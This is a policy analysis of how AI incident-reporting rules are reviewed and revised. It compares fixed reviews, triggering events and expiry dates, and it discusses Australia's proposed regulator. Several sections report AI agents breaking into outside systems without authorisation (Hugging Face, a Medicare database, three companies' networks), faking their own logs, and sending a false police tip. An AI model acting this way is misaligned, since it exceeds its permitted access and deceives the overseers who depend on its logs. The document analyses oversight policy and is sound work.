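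Both measurements are fair. A company cannot report what it has not noticed, so a legal deadline should run from discovery. But such a deadline would not have helped the police, who might have acted on false information in the meantime. Almost all of the delay was in detection, so a duty to monitor agents would address it better than a shorter reporting deadline. The key practices recommend monitoring for unexpected activity but do not require it.

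It is also unclear whose discovery counts when a developer's models run elsewhere. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems while an outside laboratory was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The laboratory was arguably the operator, since it was running the test, and the key practices are written for organisations that evaluate agents as well as those that train them. Google and the laboratory could each have assumed that the other would report. Michael's process could prevent this by requiring both to report unless one confirms that the other has filed, as NHTSA now does for crashes.

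#### What happens to a company that stays silent

The guidance is voluntary, so nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. The task force has warned that it will not tolerate irresponsibility, but there is no known scale of penalties. It might exclude a company from government contracts or criticise it in public. Companies therefore cannot estimate how serious the consequences of not reporting would be, or be sure what would satisfy the task force.

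General criminal law doesn't fill the gap. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded their access. When an agent acts by itself, no clearly responsible person had that intent. They conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility for their agents' break-ins. If they are right, a company loses little by staying silent and may attract unwelcome attention by reporting.

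### The risk of a candid report

The more useful a report is to investigators, the more it can hurt the company that wrote it. According to Hoefer, under the key practices organisations should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write a report afterwards. Tamper resistance matters because METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their logs in July. A good report would state what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information.

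Companies that report AI control incidents currently have little legal protection. The 2015 Act covers the sharing of technical details about cyber threats, and a visa form that a model filed by mistake contains no such details. The task force's November discussion of disclosure without legal consequences was about banks, energy companies and other victims of attacks. Exempting a developer from all legal consequences would be much harder to justify when its own agent caused the damage.

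The government could limit regulatory liability for a trial period, such as 12 months. Federal regulators could quickly promise this for their own enforcement decisions, and after a year they could see whether reports had increased. But they could not prevent a state attorney general from investigating, or a victim from suing, without an act of Congress. They would also have to say whether the incident itself must fall within the 12 months or only the report. If the incident must, the visa applications of May 2026 would be too old for a scheme that began in November. If only the report must, companies would have a good reason to search their old logs before the year was over.

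The second version would be more useful in 2026. Anthropic detected the police tip more than two months after it happened, and other developers may well have similar cases in their records. The protection should cover only what a company reports promptly after finding it, so that no company benefits from delaying a report. It should also leave victims free to claim compensation. Its purpose is to get the facts, and the State Department or a police force has no reason to pay for a developer's failed test.

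### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord of September had no official dates for its main promises. On 3 December the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news outlet Semafor. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, gives the details:

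| Goal | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Form an internal safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire outside auditors | 31 December 2026 |
| Create an independent board to review how the company carries out the accord | 31 January 2027 |
| Write standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, names the same six companies that signed in September. The accord is still nonbinding, so they can miss the dates, but a public deadline makes a failure easy to see. The EU has a legal duty to assess its guidance "regularly", but a failure is harder to see without a deadline.

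None of the four goals is about reporting incidents. Michael's process has no announced completion date, so the part of the October programme that told companies to act "immediately" now has no deadline. The task force's own report might cover that part. The report is due on 31 January 2027 if the 120 days began on 3 October, or on 12 February if they began at the first formal meeting.

The auditors could still improve reporting by finding incidents that a company missed or would rather not mention, and NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend working with independent auditors. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and an auditor who finds an unreported escape needs to know whether the contract allows them to tell the government. The companies could settle this before 31 December by adding a right to notify the agencies to those contracts.

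IT之家 also reports that nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" that the new internal controls must monitor. The definition will determine how much the auditors see. For example, a definition that covered only products and customer data would have excluded the July breach, which started in a research environment with a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Voluntary guidance or a statute

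Speed is the best argument for the voluntary approach. Within three months of OpenAI's disclosure, the agencies had a definition that covers near misses, internal events and unreleased models. None of the statutes in the earlier sections covers all of these, and each would take months or years to amend. Companies had less reason to resist the wide definition because nobody can punish them for reading it narrowly. Anthropic also told the government about the visa applications before the task force demanded anything, which supports the case for voluntary reporting.

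Australia's month-long wait and Google's silence until a newspaper called both count against voluntary reporting. GovAI finds that the limited, voluntary investigations of some recent incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was narrow. A company that investigates itself voluntarily can decide how far to go. When OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach in the EU, the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. A US agency that received an equally limited voluntary report could ask for more information, but the key practices would give it no power to require it.

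*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed a much stronger system more than a year before the breach. A developer would write a "national security case", a set of claims about the system that supports its release, before releasing a frontier model to the public. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The agency could coordinate an emergency response and would have the authority to obtain information to investigate the cause.

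Like the definition in the key practices, this one adapts without an amendment, because a developer would write a new case for each new model. It also has a similar weakness, since few events would contradict a case that claims little. An agency could address this by rejecting vague cases, which it cannot do with an operator's internal rules. But the proposal ties the case to public release, so it could miss a prototype like the one behind the July breach, whereas the key practices apply from development onwards.

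The two approaches would work better together. Congress could require developers to send a short notice to one named agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, give that agency power to investigate, and penalize developers that fail to report. It could instruct the agencies to define an incident in a rule based on the key practices, and let them amend that rule. Reporting near misses could stay voluntary until the severity scores exist, because until then developers could not tell which ones deserve a report. Copying the October definition into the statute would be a mistake, because companies would remain legally bound by version 1.0 even if the agencies published a version 2.0 with better wording for "significant".

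## Fixed reviews, triggering events and expiry dates compared

Governments have three ways to make sure somebody reviews a reporting text. A fixed review is a duty to re-examine the text on set dates, whatever has happened. A triggering event is a specified event that obliges an authority to re-examine the text sooner. An expiry date makes the text lapse unless somebody renews it. The table compares the nine texts from the six cases. Where a text has no newer version, the gap runs to early December 2026.

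| Text | Who can change it | What prompts a change | Longest gap | Last change in what gets reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's incident guide, SP 800-61 | NIST | NIST's own judgement | 12 years 8 months | Neither wider nor narrower, but more general |
| Rule under the 2022 Act | CISA | A statutory deadline, which CISA missed | 32 months since the proposal | No duty in force yet |
| 2015 Act on information sharing | Congress | Expiry dates | About 11 years with the same definitions | None, because only the expiry date moved |
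| NHTSA's crash order | NHTSA | Complaints, experience and a new administration | 25 months | Narrower |
| Computing threshold in the 2023 executive order | The Commerce Secretary, until January 2025 | Updates "as needed" | Almost 15 months without an update | Revocation ended the duty |
| California's SB 53 | The Legislature | Yearly advice on who must report; the July breach | 14 months | None yet, but a pending bill would widen it |
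| New York's RAISE Act | The legislature, with an agency for details | The governor's wish to match California | 8 months | Apparently narrower |
| EU guidance on Article 73 | The European Commission | "Regular" assessment with no interval | 14 months since the draft | Still a draft, narrower than the Act on fundamental rights |
| Key practices of October 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA | The summer's breaches | Under 2 months | Wider |

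No scheduled review has changed any of these texts so far, and California's first review is not due until 1 January 2027. Only the October guidance clearly widened reporting, and it followed a series of incidents. The narrower versions resulted from bargaining with companies or other governments, or from a new administration.

Nine texts are too few to prove this pattern, but it has a plausible explanation. Companies know what a report costs them and take part in every consultation, while the people who would benefit from a wider reporting duty mostly don't know it until something has gone wrong. If so, guidance that changes only when somebody complains will tend to get narrower between incidents. A fixed review at least gives both sides a chance to argue for changes at the same time, as NHTSA's paperwork renewal did in 2026.

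### Scheduled reviews in other fields

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) looked for US programmes that routinely update old rules to reflect new evidence. Of the 32 initiatives it assembled, mostly in the environment, health and safety, five had both a prior commitment to re-evaluate a policy from scratch and a systematic effort to collect new facts for that re-evaluation.

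Many of the others were announced but never carried out. Six were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that anyone had kept them. Some agencies changed rules without collecting evidence. NHTSA published a series of studies on how well its road safety rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used them to adjust a rule.

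The best-developed programme covers air pollution. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. The agency has fallen behind schedule and began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. But it completed reviews for all six, and many standards changed, some becoming stricter and some looser.

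For fine dust, the reviews changed what the agency measured as well as the limit. The original standard counted all suspended particles. Studies then linked the harm to smaller ones, so the agency switched to particles under 10 micrometres and later added a limit for those under 2.5. AI reporting rules need this kind of correction more than new numbers, because the July breach fell outside California's rules due to their definition of an incident, not their computing threshold. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme timed to inform the next dust reviews, but AI regulators have no equivalent yet.

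In aviation, events rather than fixed dates trigger reviews. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident, and then sends recommendations to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It also studies near misses. McCray and colleagues cite a count of well over 10,000 Board recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities had carried out more than 80 per cent of them. Congress made the Board independent in 1975, after cargo doors on DC-10 aircraft failed in flight and critics accused the FAA, among others, of resisting the Board's earlier advice.

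In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. California's law partly follows this model, since a state department advises and the Legislature decides. The European Commission assesses its own guidance, and the three US agencies that wrote the October practices will assess theirs.

#### The wording of the duty

Bennear and Wiener (2021) found that agencies are more likely to carry out a review if the law names an interval. This is partly because petitioners can sometimes enforce a date in court. Their report, *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, draws on documents and interviews with agency staff and was written for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. Their short account of the project in The Regulatory Review, *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency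 Regulation* (2021), counts at least 20 statutes that require a review at a fixed interval and at least 20 more that say "periodically" or "from time to time". The EU's "regularly" and the executive order's "as needed on a regular basis" belong to the vaguer group.

Setting a review interval does not guarantee a review. The workplace safety agency told Bennear and Wiener that it was still working through a backlog of first reviews under a ten-year requirement dating from 1980. The EPA often missed an eight-year deadline for its standards on hazardous air pollutants. It did better on the six common pollutants once it had staff work on the evidence continuously instead of starting from nothing every five years.

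Nobody has good evidence on the best interval. Bennear and Wiener argue that it should be shorter where conditions change faster and longer where reviews cost more, but they found that statutes rarely include a reason for the interval they set. Staff at the White House budget office told them there was little data to judge by. A yearly review of AI guidance is therefore a reasonable guess based on the speed of change, not a research finding. A five-year cycle would clearly be too slow. If one had started when President Biden signed the 2022 Act, the first review would still be three months away.

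These studies rely heavily on what officials said about their own work, and none of the fields they cover changed as fast as AI. They support the modest conclusion that fixed reviews can work if the law names a date, someone outside the agency can enforce it, and the agency collects evidence between reviews.

#### Research on expiry dates

Expiry dates have a more mixed record. *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (Ranchordás, 2015) argues that some temporary uncertainty may be needed to keep laws in step with society, and that this can make the law more certain in the long run. A company that knows a rule will be reconsidered in 2029 can plan for that, whereas an outdated permanent rule may change at any time.

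Early US sunset laws mostly required legislatures to renew whole agencies. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that these laws probably brought gains only once, because the first reviews removed the least useful agencies, the rest learned how to survive, and the process became routine. The think tank sees more promise in requiring legislatures to renew the rules themselves.

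Bennear and Wiener found that the threat of expiry motivates an agency to review its programmes. The US Department of Agriculture puts a lot of work into its reviews before Congress renews the Farm Bill. But the threat doesn't ensure that Congress acts on time. Renewal is supposed to happen every five years but often takes six or seven.

### A model of the waiting time

A simple model shows how the choice between dates and events affects speed. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real agency.

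Suppose that AI changes in a way that makes a text wrong, and that this happens at a random moment between two reviews held T months apart. The next review starts somewhere between 0 and T months later, or T/2 on average. Redrafting then takes L months, so the average wait for new text is

T/2 + L

If the agency instead starts work as soon as it notices a triggering event, D months after the change, the wait is

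D + L

With yearly reviews (T = 12), six months of redrafting (L = 6) and one month to notice the event (D = 1), the fixed review takes 12 months on average to update the guidance and the trigger takes 7. The trigger is faster as long as D is less than half of T, here six months.

| Interval between reviews | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 18 months |
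| 24 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| 60 months | 36 months | 66 months |

Shorter intervals between reviews bring diminishing returns because redrafting still takes six months. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes quarterly or half-yearly reviews for government AI projects, covering incidents, near misses, model updates and changes in how independently a system works. A quarterly review of national reporting guidance would begin before the agency had finished redrafting after the previous one. Quarterly reviews would suit a form or a list of examples, which staff can change in days.

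Faster redrafting helps under either system. Cutting L from six months to three saves as much time as doubling the number of yearly reviews. NIST took a year to get SP 800-61 from draft to final text. With L = 12, the wait is 18 months under fixed reviews and 13 under a trigger, so the trigger's five-month advantage is a smaller share of the total.

#### When the model misleads

The model assumes that every review takes place. If an agency holds each scheduled review with probability p, and otherwise waits for the next date, the average wait grows to

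T/2 + T(1 − p)/p + L

If each yearly review has an even chance of being skipped, the figure doubles to 24 months. That may be more realistic, given what McCray and colleagues found about promised review cycles.

It also assumes that the trigger catches every change. If it catches only 60 per cent, the other 40 per cent never lead to new text when the agency relies on triggers alone. If the agency also holds a yearly review, the review picks up those changes after 12 months on average, and the overall average wait is about 9 months (0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 12). That is two months longer than with a perfect trigger and three months shorter than with yearly reviews alone.

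D is easy to underestimate because it starts when AI changes, not when the news breaks. The public learned within about ten days that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the US agencies published their guidance 87 days after that. But models could already find and exploit unknown flaws before July, so those figures make the system look quicker than it was.

Finally, an average gives every delay equal weight. Taking a year to correct an outdated link does little harm, but taking a year to correct a definition that leaves out escaped agents could be serious. A government would reasonably choose triggers that catch the most dangerous changes, even if they miss most of the others.

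### Triggers that officials can observe

A trigger should be an event that officials can recognise without first debating the questions the review is meant to answer. If the trigger were "a significant advance in AI", officials would spend months debating whether one had happened. The table lists proposed triggers for changes in AI's abilities, its uses and attackers' methods, and for unforeseen incidents. The numbers are only examples.

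| What has changed | Trigger | Who declares it | How somebody could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What models can do | A model passes a named test for the first time, such as taking over a realistic company network without human help | A government testing institute | A developer withholds its best model or runs the test badly |
| How people use AI | A tenth of businesses in an official survey let agents make payments, or one agent product passes a million users | The statistics office or the regulator | Companies avoid the word "agent" or split a product in two |
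| How attackers work | The national cyber agency reports a marked rise in one type of attack | The cyber agency | Companies have little influence, but officials may soften the wording |
| Incidents that fit no category | Staff receive three reports in six months that they cannot classify | The office that receives the reports | Companies or officials force the reports into an existing category |

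#### Capability tests

The institute should be able to act on a result from any model, including one that anybody can download, so that no single developer can delay a review by keeping its model from the testers. It would also help the institute to hear about models before their release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, recommends that developers write a new risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. It notes that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. An institute that waited for public releases would have added those six weeks to D.

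Events that disprove developers' safety claims could also trigger a review of the guidance. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a scheme under which a developer might claim that its system cannot help a technically skilled person without security expertise to find and exploit flaws in a realistic setting. The developer would have to report any event that disproved this claim. If events disproved similar claims for several models, officials would have good reason to think their guidance was out of date as well.

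#### New uses

Usage figures are public or easy to obtain, and using them doesn't require anybody to admit a failure. Meta's agent system would have passed a limit of one million soon after its release, triggering a review in autumn 2026. Reviewers could have considered who should report when such an agent does something its operator never intended.

The drawback is that the number of users is only a loose guide to risk. A harmless shopping assistant could pass a million users while a much riskier tool for managing power stations had only fifty. The regulator would therefore need the authority to start a review of a small but dangerous use even if it has not reached the user threshold.

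Companies' questions are another good signal. FAA staff told Bennear and Wiener that they see it as a sign of an outdated rule when many companies ask for the same exemption, as happened with drones. An AI regulator could log every request for advice on whether an event is reportable and open a review once, say, five companies had asked the same thing. This trigger is harder to evade than most, because companies that ask usually want the answer.

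#### Incidents without a category

Wei and Heim warn that new abilities can appear unexpectedly after release and create types of incident that nobody anticipated. No list of triggers can name these in advance, but somebody can still detect them by counting how often people tick a box for "other" on the reporting form.

Under California's definition, this trigger could have worked in the summer of 2026. SB 53 handled three events in three months badly or not at all: the German website, the Medicare portal and Hugging Face. But the state would have had to hear about them, and companies have no duty to report events outside the definition. The count should therefore include voluntary reports, press stories and reports that officials rejected because the events didn't qualify.

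#### Who declares and what follows

An office that has to rewrite the guidance when it is wrong has an incentive to overlook its errors, which is a reason to let a different body declare that a triggering event has occurred. Accident investigators and the FAA divide the work this way in aviation. Where this is too expensive, the office could publish the count that the trigger is based on every month, so that outsiders can see when it passes the limit.

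The declaration should oblige the agency to decide, within perhaps 30 days, whether to revise the text, but not to revise it, since a review may well show that the old wording still works. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes a useful precedent in DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools. The standard specifies which changes to a tool require a new approval, and the applicant, not the certifier, has to prove that a change makes no difference. Under a similar rule for reporting guidance, an agency that left its text unchanged after a trigger would have to publish its reasons.

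There is a serious case against listing triggers. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) observes that the main AI governance frameworks can be adapted but do not specify what information should lead to a change. It argues that this may be an advantage, because regulators can respond to things that a list would have missed. But the EU and the Commerce Department had this freedom and neither finished a revision, which suggests that freedom alone is not enough. A list can specify when an agency must conduct a review and still leave it free to conduct one at other times.

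### Slow changes that set off no trigger

Triggers work badly when guidance goes out of date gradually. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it falls by about 14 per cent a month, so no single month's change stands out. An agency could make a tenfold fall the trigger, but somebody would have to measure progress regularly to know when it had happened, which amounts to a fixed review.

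Harm can also be too thinly spread to notice. McCray and colleagues describe this problem in the US system for reporting the side effects of new drugs. A busy doctor had to suspect that the drug was causing the problem, doubt their own choice of treatment, and take the trouble to file a report. Widespread calls for reform came only after headlines about the painkiller Vioxx. The Institute of Medicine then proposed a fixed review of all the evidence on each new drug after five years on the market. A chatbot that slightly worsens many users' delusions would probably also fail to trigger a review, because each case would have other possible explanations.

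Fixed reviews have their own weakness because everyone knows when they will happen. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses audits of AI companies and warns that employees may temporarily change how they work around the expected date. With a review of government guidance, companies could instead hold back awkward evidence until just after the review closes. If reviews were yearly, this would delay any response to the evidence by most of a year, unless a triggering event reopened the question. This is another reason to use triggering events alongside fixed reviews.

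### Gaps after an expiry date

Of the three mechanisms, only an expiry date changes the law when nobody acts. This gives whoever would lose from a lapse a reason to push for renewal. When the 2015 Act lapsed, companies lost legal protection and lobbied to get it back. But if a reporting duty had an expiry date, companies that disliked the duty could escape it by delaying its renewal. Expiry dates are therefore riskier for reporting duties than for legal protections.

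It also matters who can renew the text. NHTSA has replaced its crash order before every expiry date, because its own officials can issue a new version. Renewing the 2015 Act requires a vote in Congress, and the Act has lapsed twice. Legislatures should be wary of putting an expiry date on anything that only they can renew.

A timely renewal may still improve nothing, as the 2015 Act's unchanged definitions show. WFD's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny* treats reviews as central to whether expiry dates work in emergency laws. Ranchordás (2021) warns in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* that badly designed legal experiments cannot show much about whether a rule worked. A temporary reporting rule would need a plan from the start for what to measure, such as how many reports led to a fix and how many incidents reached officials by another route.

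A safer expiry clause would keep the old text in force after the expiry date but require the agency to publish a reason for each month it goes without a decision. For a computing threshold, the law could set a lower number that applies automatically if the agency fails to confirm the old one. A threshold would then always be in force, and developers who wanted a higher one would want the review done on time.

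### Australia's proposed reporting rules

Australia is about to make these choices. On 18 September 2026, ABC News reported that proposed national standards for AI companies and data centres could require the companies to report "rogue AI" incidents. The journalist who shared the story in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026) was pleasantly surprised that the plan covered frontier model safety, which experts had long asked for.

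Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a firmer version on 10 November. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that companies would have to report breaches and accept independent checks of frontier models, and a new regulator would oversee them. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* adds that the plan includes security controls throughout development and deployment, so the rules could apply to models before release. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects legislation in early 2027 and reports that the government has not yet specified the penalties.

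The plan is a clear example of change after a triggering event. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, links it to the OpenAI agent that got into a Medicare database in June. The government ordered a rapid review in September, after OpenAI told it about the incident, and accepted all 18 recommendations in November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents.

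In the model's terms, D was about three months, from the incident in June to the review in September. L will be at least four months if the bill appears in January, plus the time Parliament takes. About a month of D was OpenAI's delay in telling the government. A duty to report within days would remove most of that delay the next time, so the reporting rule itself could also be revised sooner.

The words "including but not limited to" are a good start because they leave room for incidents that nobody has thought of. They would work best if Parliament put a broad duty in the statute and let the regulator define reportable incidents and deadlines by rule. If Parliament wrote the definition into the statute, as California did, the regulator would have to wait for an amendment even when it knew the definition was out of date.

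The government has apparently not said how it will keep the rules current. A fixed review date is the most important thing to add. The statute could require a review, by the same day each year, of the definition, the deadline and the list of who must report, and require the regulator to publish the result. A requirement to review them "regularly" would probably achieve as little as it has in the EU.

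Triggers could cover the months in between. The Australian AI Safety Institute would be a natural choice to declare these triggers, because it helped with the rapid review and will not enforce the rules if the new regulator does. The Medicare incident, in which an agent entered a government system without permission, would be a good test of the wording. A definition that required injury or major damage would probably have excluded the incident, as California's would have.

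An expiry date would add little. Parliament would have to renew the law, and companies that dislike reporting could benefit if the renewal was late. The government can call the first version a trial and still let the reporting duty continue until Parliament replaces it.

Australia could also publish more of what it learns. Bot Mutiny writes that the government released the recommendations but not the review's findings, perhaps for security reasons. ACUS's *Periodic Retrospective Review* advises US agencies to explain publicly what information they considered in a review. Without at least a summary of the findings, outsiders cannot check whether the new definition would have covered what happened in June.

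## What revision costs and how the costs can be reduced

A yearly review of the kind Australia could adopt would have drawbacks. Each new definition makes it harder to tell whether incidents are becoming more common, and companies have to retrain staff and ask their lawyers what has changed. Lobbyists get another chance to weaken the rules. Some of the effort may also be wasted if older security standards already deal with the problem. Agencies can avoid much of this by changing how they revise, without revising less often.

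### Comparing numbers across a change of definition

Suppose a regulator receives 40 incident reports in one year. It then widens its definition to include near misses, and receives 130 reports the next year. This looks like an increase of 225 per cent. But only 50 of the 130 reports meet the old definition, so the like-for-like increase is 25 per cent:

(130 − 40) / 40 = 225%

(50 − 40) / 40 = 25%

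The other 80 reports describe events that nobody had to report in the first year. There could have been 20 such events that year or 200. A third year, also invented, shows why the regulator should keep the two groups apart:

| Year | Meet the old definition | Meet only the new definition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Not collected | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| 3 | 55 | 62 | 117 |

The total falls by 10 per cent in the third year, while incidents that meet the old definition rise by 10 per cent. Someone who saw only the total would think things were improving.

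To produce this table, the regulator needs each report to be labelled with the edition of the guidance that applied. It also needs an overlap period of a year or two, during which staff check every report against both the old and new definitions. This is easy when the new definition is wider, because companies still report everything that meets the old one. When the new definition is narrower, the regulator can re-sort its old reports under it, but no longer receives reports of the events it has dropped, as with NHTSA and crashes that ended only in a tow. An overlap would then require companies to keep sending at least a simple count of those events for a year.

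US cybersecurity policy has suffered from a lack of comparable figures. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* (2025) argues that after years of strategies and regulations, policymakers still don't know how much harm cyber incidents cause or whether the situation is getting better.

#### Categories that age

Categories that are never revised can become uninformative as AI changes. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a scheme that sorts incidents by the AI technique involved. If it had been created before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, it would now classify most incidents as "other". They leave open the question of how to choose categories that stay meaningful "without continual revision that breaks comparability over time".

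Conflicting definitions eventually have to be reconciled because a definition determines who has legal duties, but classification schemes can exist side by side because they answer different questions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, hosts several schemes, though nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

A regulator could use one classification scheme to track trends and another to learn from incidents. The first would sort incidents by harm, such as death, injury or financial loss, and would hardly ever change. The second would sort them by cause, such as reward hacking or prompt injection, and staff could update it every few months.

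#### A fixed core of questions

The form can also keep a few questions the same while the rest change. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, published a possible core in February 2025. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from four existing databases and classification schemes. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the four, and added 19 that covered something important the ten had missed. Only seven of the resulting 29 are mandatory:

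- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it, for instance as a direct cause
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, on a scale from "hazard" to "disaster"
- the type of harm

National authorities can add to the mandatory list. Perset and colleagues wanted countries to agree on a common format before setting up their own systems, because aligning those systems later would be costly. The EU, California and New York have since set up separate channels, so governments will probably bear some of that cost.

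The seven core questions still work fairly well. Hugging Face could have answered all of them on the day it disclosed the July breach, because the name of the AI system is optional. The severity scale covers near misses, and the optional questions cover how autonomous the system was and whether several AI systems interacted. But the date of the incident is also optional, which is an odd gap for statistics. A regulator that wants to measure trends should require the date and let companies mark it as known, estimated or unknown, as Sidhu and colleagues suggest for answers in first reports.

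A shared core is useful only if authorities do not change it. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, describe a list of serious medical events that the National Quality Forum, a non-profit organisation, drew up for US states to adopt. More than half the states based mandatory reporting on the list, but some used it as written, others added, removed or changed events, and others took it only as a starting point. These differences made it difficult to combine the states' figures nationally.

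Making a voluntary scheme mandatory can distort the numbers even more. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse medical events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The voluntary system covered only death, permanent harm and severe temporary harm, which may explain part of the gap. If Congress made the October guidance on control incidents binding, reports could rise steeply even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

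#### What an unbroken series would show

Even if the definition never changed, the number of reports would be a poor measure of risk. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number also depends on how widely people use the systems and how likely anyone is to notice and report an incident. In the invented example, if the number of AI agents in use had doubled while like-for-like reports rose by 25 per cent, reports per agent would have fallen by 37.5 per cent.

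Abraham and colleagues borrow methods from disease monitoring. They correct incident counts for late reporting, divide them by a measure of use and adjust for media attention. For autonomous vehicle incidents, they could use miles driven in California as the measure of use. Reports came an average of 170 days after the incident, so the most recent months always look safer than they were. They found the statistical models inadequate on their own and recommend that experts use them to judge which of six phases a type of incident has reached, such as rare, rapidly expanding, or common but under control.

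A change of definition is less damaging because experts can allow for it in their judgements. A regulator that has no idea how many agents are in use would probably learn more by asking developers for that number than by keeping an outdated definition to keep its data comparable over time.

### The burden on companies

Companies were complaining about incident reporting before AI agents caused any incidents. Inside Cybersecurity's *U.S. Chamber offers recommendations for global policymakers on cyber incident reporting* (2024) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, urged governments to harmonise their rules. The Chamber called the fragmented approach "increasingly burdensome" and said it drained resources from cyber defence. An analysis in Lawfare cites a count of 45 cyber reporting requirements across 22 US agencies. The requirements differ partly because the law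 authorises each agency to collect reports for its own mission.

The Chamber objected to the number of different rules, but frequent revision makes this problem worse. A company subject to 15 requirements, each revised every three years on its own schedule, would face an average of five changes a year. If the agencies all made their changes on the same annual date, the company would have to update its procedures only once a year.

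Developers use automated monitors to find suspicious activity, so each update involves software as well as paperwork. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A new definition can therefore mean both adjusting the monitors and teaching engineers and support staff what to look for.

#### Notice and timing

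Companies need some notice before a new definition binds them. NHTSA gave 40 days' notice of its 2023 crash-reporting amendment and 53 days' notice in 2025. About 60 days seems reasonable for a wider definition of an AI incident. A narrower one needs hardly any notice, because a company that keeps reporting too much for a few weeks breaks no rule.

If changes to the guidance are grouped on one date each year, an agency that discovers a serious gap the day after would have to wait almost a year to close it. To reduce this delay, the agency could ask for voluntary reports immediately and make them mandatory on the next annual date, or sooner if the gap is dangerous. It could publish new examples at any time, as long as they only explain the existing duty.

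The agency must also specify which version of the guidance applies when a company finds an old incident. Anthropic's model sent the false police tip in July 2026, but the company detected it only in September. If a mandatory definition had changed in August, Anthropic would have needed to know which text applied. The version in force on the date of discovery is the better choice, because staff then work with only one version at a time. For statistics, the agency should still sort incidents by the date they happened.

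Legal certainty also depends on how clear the text is. California has not changed its definition since SB 53 took effect, yet officials and legislators disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable. A new definition that settled the question would make companies more certain of their duties.

#### One form for several authorities

A single form would let a company report the same facts once. It could start with core questions like the OECD's, then show extra questions for each authority with jurisdiction. If New York changed one of its questions, only companies reporting to New York would see the change.

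The form should also separate the first notice from later reports. Sidhu and colleagues recommend asking at first only for what a reporter can reasonably provide, and giving each incident an ID that links later reports to it. Most revisions would then affect the later, more technical questions, so staff who send the first notice during an emergency could keep using a form they know.

Someone has to be responsible for updating a shared form. If every authority must agree to each change, the form will go out of date faster than separate forms would. The authorities could reduce this risk by requiring joint agreement only for changes to the form's core.

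#### Testing the volume first

One badly drafted revision could cost more than several good ones. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. CalMatters counted only dozens of disclosed loss-of-control incidents. The two figures measure different things, but they show how much the number of reports could depend on the wording of a near-miss rule.

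Suppose a rule produced 30,000 reports a year. If officials spent 15 minutes reading each one, the work would take 7,500 hours, or about four full-time staff. If companies spent two hours preparing each one, it would take them 60,000 hours, or more than 30 full-time staff. A regulator could estimate this workload before the rule takes effect by asking a few developers to apply the draft definition to one month of their existing records.

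### Opportunities to narrow the duty

Every revision reopens the argument about what companies must report, so people who support the current text have reason to fear that the next review will weaken it. California's legislators weakened SB 53 in the bill's last weeks to satisfy opponents, and NHTSA removed several types of crash from its reporting requirements after companies complained.

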